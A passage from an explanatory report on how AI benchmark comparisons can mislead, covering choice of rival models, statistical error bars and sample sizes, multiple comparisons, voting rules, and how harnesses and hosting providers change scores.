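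| American rival | Benchmarks where DeepSeek V4 is ahead | Level | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

DeepSeek V4's scores are the same whichever rival is in the table, but the choice of rival changes how it compares. With only GPT-5.4 mini in the table, DeepSeek V4 would never lose, though GPT-5.4 mini has no score on one of the nine benchmarks because its run had technical problems. With only Opus 4.6, the two models would look roughly even, and with only GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 would not win on any benchmark.

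Someone who wanted to make DeepSeek look better could therefore leave out GPT-5.5 or replace it with an older release. They could also run GPT-5.5 with less reasoning effort, so it is useful that CAISI printed the reasoning level beside each model's name. A weaker rival can also be the right comparison, as GPT-5.4 mini would be for a buyer who is considering only cheap models. A table made for that buyer would mislead readers who took it as a comparison with the best American models.

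### When developers rerun a rival's score

Rerunning a rival's model can make the conditions of a comparison more equal, but it also gives one competitor control over another's score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists this among the ways comparisons with competing models go wrong. A slightly different prompt, a shorter text limit or software that fails to recognise a correct answer can lower the rival's score.

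Stoltz and colleagues cite two reviews that suggest such problems are common in research papers. Chandak and colleagues (2025) re-examined seven papers that claimed to improve the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The papers reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier publications had, which accounted for the apparent gains. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked at 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with conventional numerical methods. According to Stoltz and colleagues, 60 of the 76 (79%) had understated what conventional methods could do.

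Neither review measured how often AI companies understate their rivals in release tables, and the review of equation solvers is not about language models. But researchers in both fields had the same incentive, since a weak baseline makes a new method look better. An error that favors one's own method is also less likely to prompt a second check.

Rerun scores can also differ without much effect on a comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic's results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the test itself and got 60%. The 2.1-point gap is no evidence that Anthropic handicapped its rival, because chance or a difference in harness could easily produce it. But a model that scored 59% would appear to beat Astra if compared with Anthropic's figure and lose to it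 if compared with Artificial Analysis's.

When a rival's developer has published its own score, a table can print that score beside the one from the rerun. If the two agree, readers can be more confident that the rerun was done properly. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond before relying on its own setup. A match makes a faulty setup less likely, but it is weak evidence that the setup also works for longer tasks that involve tools.

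### American tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's comparisons are useful for studying the choice of rivals because CAISI has explained some of its choices and changed others over time. Its first evaluation, published in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. CAISI did the evaluation in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told it to study leading Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

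CAISI reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. Comparing each side's best model is reasonable if the question is who leads. But if CAISI picked the best American model separately for each benchmark, it compared the highest of four American scores with a single DeepSeek score each time. The result would then show that American developers together led on almost every benchmark, but not that any single American model did.

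On security, CAISI used R1-0528 instead, because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. This choice favoured DeepSeek, so it cannot explain why DeepSeek came out worse.

CAISI wrote in its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American models, but the supporting figure covered only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. This shows that DeepSeek was not the cheapest option, but not that American models were generally cheaper.

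Tom's Hardware (2025) objected that CAISI's tests left out V3.2, which DeepSeek released that same week. CAISI could hardly have finished testing such a new model, but the US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that DeepSeek "lags far behind", and many readers would have assumed that this included its newest model. A claim about a developer can go out of date within days, even if the evaluation of specific versions behind it is sound.

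To choose an American model for its 2026 cost comparison with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded every one that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The rule makes it harder to pick a convenient rival after seeing the results, although a different threshold for "significantly" might have left another model.

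CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing how the models scored. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI found V4 weaker on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software benchmark and a set of difficult hacking challenges.

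Choosing tests in advance does not guarantee a balanced set. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's results included only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, where it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 and 17 points. These two of the nine benchmarks therefore carried 40% of the weight, while the three mathematics benchmarks, on which V4 beat Opus 4.6, shared 20%. Weighting all nine equally would probably have made V4 look closer to the frontier. There is a case for CAISI's choice, however, because all four models scored at least 90% on the mathematics benchmarks, so those scores were a poor measure of how far apart the models were.

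### How many months behind are open-weight models?

The V4 result is one of several attempts to express a gap in months. An evaluator scores an open-weight model and finds when the leading models reached the same level. CAISI did this by fitting a trend line through the leading models' estimated capabilities. The size of the gap depends on which models define the lead and how the evaluator matches the open-weight model to them.

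The figures for V4 show why the matching rule matters. CAISI estimated V4's capability at 800 points and Opus 4.6's at 999, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. V4's margin of error of 28 points would then equal a little under a month in either direction, which is too small to explain the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

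Now suppose V4 had scored 990, just below Opus 4.6. An evaluator who matched it with the most recent American model it had equalled would still choose GPT-5 and report a lag of eight months. A trend line between the two American models would give a lag of a little over two months. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who compared the two results would think the open model had caught up by almost six months.

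The reference group also varies between estimates. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about 4 months overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI's figure of about 8 months comes from comparing the best publicly released Chinese and American models across five domains. These estimates are compatible because they cover different groups of models and different tasks. All three lags would be longer if the frontier included stronger models that developers had not yet released.

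The choice of open model also matters. On CAISI's cyber benchmark, V4 solved 32% of tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. CAISI later judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to be similar to those of Opus 4.6 but below those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An official who wants to know when dangerous cyber skills will become freely available should look at the best open model in that domain. A lag averaged over all domains, or measured on a model that is weak at cyber tasks, would overstate the time remaining.

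## How many questions and attempts does a fair comparison need?

Even when the tests, versions and rivals are well chosen, two equally good models will rarely get the same score, because each score contains some chance error. Before drawing conclusions from a gap in scores, we need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a randomly drawn item right. Its result on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get over all the items that could have been in the benchmark:

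SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 77% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

When two scores are independent, their variances add, so the gap between two such models has a standard error of 3.0 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points and a margin of about 8. On a benchmark of this length, the lead of 72 over 65 from the start of this report could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

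These formulas are old, but AI developers rarely used them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, noted that developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain its lead. Miller proposed printing a standard error under every score.

### Comparing two models item by item

Two models that take the same test usually find the same items hard. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the gap between them changes much less. A paired analysis makes use of this by taking the difference between the models' results on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference. If both scores have the same standard error and the item results have a correlation of ρ, then

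SE of the gap = SE × √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap on GPQA Diamond from 4.2 points to 3.0. Getting the same reduction without pairing would take twice as many questions.

The improvement comes from having fewer disagreements, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can create a gap. If two models each score 77% and their results are unrelated, they will disagree on about 70 of the 198 items. With a correlation of 0.5 they disagree on about 35, so chance alone tends to produce a smaller gap. One model then needs to get about 12 more of these items right than the other, a lead of 6 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

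Miller gives a fictional example of how much this can change a conclusion. A model called Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 coding problems) and 2.7 points on MGSM (school mathematics in several languages). Its rival, Galleon, leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, because its 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. Without these intervals, most readers would pick Dreadnought.

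A paired analysis needs each model's result on every item, but a release table gives only totals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of the gap was usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 would give. Readers who have only totals can therefore use 3.0 points as a rough standard error for a gap on GPQA Diamond, provided both models answered the same items under the same conditions. Wang found some exceptions and tested only benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong.

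### How many items does it take to detect a gap?

If the true gap between two models is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests will miss it, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The usual target is to detect the gap in 80% of tests, which requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For GPQA Diamond with paired results, that is about 8.4 points.

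Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed. The figures below assume that both models score around 77% and answer each item once.

| True gap | Items needed, independent scores | Items needed, paired with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,110 | 560 |
| 3 points | 3,090 | 1,540 |
| 1 point | 27,800 | 13,900 |

Few benchmarks in release tables have enough questions to detect a one-point gap, and some developers report results on only a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which reduces the number of questions further.

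Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where Miller's own formula gives 1/12, and the corrected number is about 730. But the example also assumes that scores have no run-to-run noise, so 1,000 questions are too few for models that answer each question once.

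### What repeated runs can fix

Running a benchmark several times and averaging the results reduces one kind of noise and leaves another untouched. Suppose that a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance of a single result is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between items and 1/6 from luck within a run. With K runs, only the luck shrinks:

SE = √((1/12 + 1/(6K))/n)

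On 198 items, the standard error is 3.6 points with one run, 2.5 with four and 2.2 with ten. More runs cannot bring it below 2.1, because every run uses the same 198 items, and a different 198 might have been easier or harder for the model.

Wang gives the extreme example of two models that score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions, where each model always gives the same answer to a given question. The scores would not change if the test were repeated, but each has a standard error of 5 points with respect to other questions of the same kind, so the test is hardly any evidence that one model is better. Wang criticises the creators of Terminal-Bench, which had fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on the variation between runs. Such intervals are right for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for generalized accuracy.

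For the gap between two models, repeated runs are more useful. Pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of items, since both models tend to struggle with the same ones, but it cannot cancel the luck in their separate runs. Wang found that this luck was usually the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, with two typical models scoring around 50%, the gap needed for statistical significance was as follows:

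| Analysis | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, one run | 11 points |
| Independent scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little alone and a great deal together, because either one leaves the other's kind of noise in place.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. At that setting, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. A model that gets an item right 60% of the time at normal temperature may then always get it right, and one that gets it right 40% of the time may always get it wrong. This removes the chance variation between runs but increases the differences between items. In Miller's example, the variance from the choice of items triples. The average score can also change, so the test may measure a version of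 the model that nobody uses.

### Related items count for less

All these formulas assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If each group has m items and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

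1 + (m − 1)r

With r = 1, ten related items provide only as much information as one. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions in Anthropic models' results, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same questions in different languages.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small open model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary error bars hardly changed in width, so with 10 templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the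 time.

The effect is smaller when related items have less in common. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and results within a repository had a correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two repositories give only as much precision as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu studied single scores, but the precision of a comparison depends on how much the gap between two models varies from group to group. That gap could vary less than the scores do if the same templates are hard for both models.

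### Very small benchmarks

The usual error bars also become too narrow when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty about its true score. For benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

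Some prominent benchmarks are this small. An AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems, so each is worth nearly 7 percentage points. If a model solves 12 of them in one run, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 55% to 93%.

Researchers also shorten benchmarks to save money. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, October 2025) tested how well these short versions preserve the order of two models. It used results from hundreds of open models on four benchmarks and looked for the smallest score gap on the full benchmark at which the short version ranked the better model first at least 80% of the time.

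Even the best method of selecting 10 items could reliably rank two models only if they were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BBH and 6.5 on GPQA. With 10 random items from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points. With about 250 items, a gap of roughly 2 points was enough, and random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Among 32 models with about 8 billion parameters each, about half of all pairs were less than 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, too close for 25 items to rank reliably.

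A gap of 2 points needs only 250 items here, while the table above lists over 3,000 for detecting a gap of 3, because the two figures use very different standards. Putting the right model first 80% of the time takes a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas detecting the gap takes 2.8. Yauney and colleagues' standard is reasonable for a developer who wants a quick check of many versions and can accept one wrong answer in five, but it is too weak for a public claim that one model beats another.

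### Making many comparisons at once

A test at the usual 5% level will show a difference between two equal models one time in twenty. A table with many models and benchmarks allows many such tests. Ten models on a single benchmark make 45 pairs. Across 20 independent comparisons between equal models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, each difference must be significant at about the 0.1% level, which takes a gap of 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. On GPQA Diamond with paired results, this raises the required lead from about 6 points to nearly 10. Holm's method is slightly less strict: it tests the most significant pair at 5%/45, the next at 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first pair that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm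 at 5% or less.

The number of comparisons to count depends on the claim. In a table of ten models, a buyer who chose two models to compare before seeing any scores is making one comparison, while someone who scans the table for the most striking gap is comparing all 45 pairs.

Correcting too heavily for multiple tests can hide a real effect. Chan describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, a task the researchers divided into five stages. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the only question was whether the model helped with the whole task, and that adding the stages together gave a significant result. In a safety test, a missed effect can be worse than a false alarm, so applying a correction is not always the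 cautious choice.

### Evidence behind "state-of-the-art" claims

Researchers often claim more than a lead on one benchmark. According to a position paper of May 2026, between 20% and 41% of the papers accepted at each of six large AI conferences in 2025 used "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts. Oh (2026) argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that readers take this phrase to mean a clear and consistent lead, when the author may have shown only a higher average.

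Oh took the top models on ten public leaderboards, usually 20 of them, and compared every pair. The model with the higher average had to pass three checks:

- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order would take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks.

Just over half of the pairs failed at least one check. The failure rate was 39% on a version of MMLU, 44% on LiveBench (a regularly updated test of language models) and 75% on a leaderboard for forecasting time series. On MMLU, the rate was highest among the top ten models, where people are most likely to claim the state of the art.

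These checks do not replace a test for chance. On LiveBench, 56% of pairs passed all three checks but only 49% had a statistically significant difference, so some leads that looked consistent could still have been luck. On MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly but only 61% passed every check. The removal check is severe because it drops the tasks that most favour the leader.

Oh found that the failure rate on MMLU stayed about the same whether the comparison used 7 of its subjects or all 57, and concluded that adding tasks does not solve the problem. The stable rate follows almost automatically from the choice of checks, because all three are ratios or shares, which have no reason to rise or fall as similar tasks are added. More tasks would reduce the chance error in the average, but they would not turn a model that wins on half of the subjects into one that wins on most of them. Oh sensibly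 advises authors with a narrow lead to write "ranks first on this benchmark".

### One attempt, several attempts and votes

So far, a score has meant the share of items a model gets right in one attempt, which evaluators call pass@1. Averaging over more runs estimates the same quantity more precisely. Anthropic has averaged GPQA scores over 5 runs for some models and 10 for others, and the different number of runs has little effect on a comparison. Other ways of using several attempts change what the score measures.

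Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving an item in each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts give at least one success 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the time.

The formula applies to each item separately, so you can't calculate a benchmark's pass@10 from its pass@1. Suppose model A always solves the same 30% of the items and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance on every item. A leads by 30% to 20% at pass@1, but B leads by 89% to 30% at pass@10. Which is better depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can let B try ten times and keep the version that works. Someone asking for medical advice usually has no such test, so pass@1 is more relevant. Repeated attempts also matter in safety testing, since an attacker may need only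 one success.

With majority voting, the model answers k times and only its most common answer counts. Unlike pass@k, this requires no knowledge of the right answer. It helps on items that the model usually gets right and hurts on others. If a model gets a question with two possible answers right 60% of the time, the vote will be right about 71% of the time with 8 attempts, with ties broken at random, and about 95% with 64. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 29% and 5%. On questions with many possible answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, because the rest may be split among different wrong answers.

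The best-known dispute over such rules began in December 2023, when Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and listed GPT-4 at 86.4%. Gemini had answered every question 32 times with step-by-step reasoning. If enough answers agreed, the most common one counted, and otherwise the model fell back on a single answer without the reasoning. GPT-4's 86.4% came from one answer per question, after five examples in the prompt. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both rules:

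| | 32 reasoned answers and a vote | One answer after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 87.3% | 86.4% |

Gemini led by 2.7 points under one rule and trailed by 2.7 under the other. Chance can't explain the reversal, because with about 16,000 questions in MMLU, the standard error of a gap is at most 0.4 points. If we take GPT-4's conditions as the common ones, the announced lead of 3.6 points is a model difference of −2.7 plus a condition effect of 6.3.

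A similar mismatch appeared when OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024. According to Chan, its 88.7% on MMLU came from step-by-step reasoning, while the other models in the table had answered without it. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, 0.4 points above Claude 3 Opus. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, even on a benchmark as long as MMLU.

OpenAI has also changed its scoring rule between models. It reported AIME results based on a vote among 64 answers for o1, its first reasoning model, and among 8 for o3. It seems to have dropped the vote by GPT-5, for which it also reported results with tool use. In a footnote, it warned readers not to compare those directly with results without tools.

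The choice of rule mattered considerably for o1, which scored 74% on the 2024 exam with one answer per problem and 83% with the vote. A later model that scored 80% in single attempts would look worse than o1 if compared with the 83%, but the fair comparison is with o1's single-attempt score of 74%. The later model would then lead by 6 points, which is less than one problem on a 15-problem exam.

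## How much of a score comes from the conditions of testing?

The vote among 64 answers that raised o1's AIME score is one of many testing conditions that can produce a condition effect, the part of a published lead that comes from unequal conditions. Evaluators have measured some of these effects by running one model twice and changing only that condition. The effects range from undetectable to 80 points.

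### What can differ between the prompt and the score

For a coding task from SWE-bench Verified, the harness builds a prompt from a bug report and some instructions. It may also add a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the task. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's public test library sends a one-line system message to GPT-4.1, a long one to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to reasoning models. The evaluator also sets the temperature and, for many reasoning models, the effort level, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

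The model then repeatedly calls a tool, perhaps to open a file or run a command, and reads the result. The harness determines which tools are available, how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and how much time or how many steps or tokens the run can use before it stops. Every request to the model goes to a provider's servers, and every command runs in an environment such as a virtual machine. The environment can affect the score too. OpenAI reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail even when the solution was correct, depending on the operating system or Python version. Finally, a program, a person or another model scores the result.

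Some of these choices matter little. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The benchmark is so short that the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. But developers' own scores on it match those from independent runs, which also suggests that the effect is small.

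### Harnesses for coding tasks

On SWE-bench Verified, where models work with tools, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% (presumably percentage points) for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. These are the largest differences it found, so two ordinary harnesses may give closer scores.

Some older differences were even larger. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a score of 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. Different organisations ran these two tests, so other conditions may also have differed. GPT-4o's score rose from 23% to 33.2% with a change of harness, and Claude 3.7's rose from 62.3% to 70.2%.

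Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly. A model can therefore score badly because it is unused to a harness's tools, even if it could have fixed the bug with other tools. This may explain why Epoch AI finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models.

An evaluator's own harness can change too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Epoch AI's scores from January and March of that year would therefore come from different versions of the harness, unless it reran the earlier model.

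### The same model from different providers

Anyone may host an open-weight model, so evaluators can often choose between many providers. Epoch AI tested how much this choice matters by running several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Every model's score differed between providers, by amounts that varied from model to model.

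Many of the causes had nothing to do with the models' knowledge of science:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived, or returned empty or unfinished answers.
- Some cut answers off below the length they advertised. Others had limits too low for gpt-oss 120B, which needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and Epoch AI left them out.
- One provider never received the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

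When a request to the model failed, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and counted the question as wrong if it still failed. It does not normally do this for the scores it publishes. The experiment therefore measured both the reliability of the service and the quality of the answers. This is useful to a customer choosing a provider, but it exaggerates how much the model's own performance varies.

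Providers did worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for comparisons because people most want independent scores just after a release, when faulty hosting is most likely to lower an open model's scores.

How the harness contacts a provider can also affect a model's score. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, and the developer MiniMax reported a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer. Both companies have an interest in showing their models at their best.

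Epoch AI calls both the harness and the provider the biggest influence on a score. These claims are compatible if the one about harnesses refers to tasks with tools and the one about providers refers to open models on simpler tests.

### How developers ran SWE-bench Verified

Developers have changed several of these conditions between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept this setup until Opus 4.5, whose score is an average over 5 runs. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Mythos and Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 runs and used maximum reasoning effort.

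OpenAI has used only 477 of the 500 tasks since o3-mini. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI left out the other 23 for o3 and o4-mini because of problems with its infrastructure. OpenAI averaged o3-mini's score over 4 runs. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over 10 runs, apparently on all 500 tasks, and gave the model a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer. Epoch AI runs 484 tasks.

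Of these differences, the number of runs hardly matters for a comparison, and the missing tasks could matter a little more. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between 76.3% (if it fails all 23 missing tasks) and 80.9% (if it solves them all). OpenAI dropped the tasks for technical reasons, so they are probably not unusually hard, and the score on all 500 is likely to be close to 80%.

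The change in reasoning is a bigger concern because Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without reasoning and Opus 4.6 with it. A gain between their published scores could come from the newer model, the reasoning or both. On the SWE-bench website, which uses the same system prompt for all models, Willison saw that Opus 4.5 scored about one point higher than Opus 4.6. A gap that small could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the newer model was better at these tasks.

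Harness effects matter even more when the leading models' scores are close. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, dated September 1, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and GLM 5.3 sixth with 95.4%. All six models ran in the same simple harness. If a different harness had lowered the score of any one of the top five by two points, that model would have fallen below GLM 5.3.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

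The largest harness effect here comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model has the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it becomes too long.

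| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort, so there is no single harness effect to subtract from Astra's score. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter.

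ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. The policy also limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but all 12 of these runs cost more than $17,000. If the limit stopped an earlier model from finishing, its score and Astra's would also reflect different budgets.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two memory features turned on. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had a list of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

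OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it published only the combined gain from the two features. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a larger effect in the same direction.

Many people nevertheless compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra leads by 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points. The other 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points, about two-fifths of the 92.1-point gap, come from the testing conditions, including a change in reasoning effort.

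We can't tell from these numbers how far Astra would lead if both models used the Provider Adapter. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled with similar features, so the lead would probably be smaller than 92 points.

### One harness for all models, or the best for each?

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. Testing models in a common harness shows which one does better with the same software. Running each model in its best harness shows what people can achieve with that model and the software built for it.

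The main argument for a common harness is that it makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. It also prevents developers from tuning a harness to the test. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, chose this design for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model uses Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line.

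A further reason was that ARC Prize wanted to measure a model's general intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its success on the first game evidently depended on the builders' knowledge of that game.

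This is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for a particular test, but it applies less well to the Provider Adapter, which provides general memory features. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. Human players can also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, so a fair test probably shouldn't take this ability away from a model.

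Identical conditions can still favour one model, which is the argument for testing each model in its best harness. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning handicaps them more than a model that never depended on it. Scores from a common harness also give little information about the products people use. Willison similarly argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard's use of a single system prompt is fair to the models but doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

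For questions of safety, the best harness is usually more relevant than a minimal one. If officials want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, they should assume the attacker will use whichever harness works best. A low score in a minimal harness would give them false reassurance.

Nobody knows whether they have found the best harness for every model. If evaluators spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another, the scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. Comparing models in their best harnesses therefore requires similar effort for each, while a common harness must not be unusually awkward for any of them. Readers can be more confident in a ranking if both kinds of comparison produce it. If the rankings differ, which one applies depends on how the reader intends to use the models.

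### Finished tasks or partial credit

The scoring rule can decide which of two models leads, even if both run under identical conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The main score counts only tasks that a model completes in full, and a second score gives partial credit for the checkpoints it passes.

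| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |

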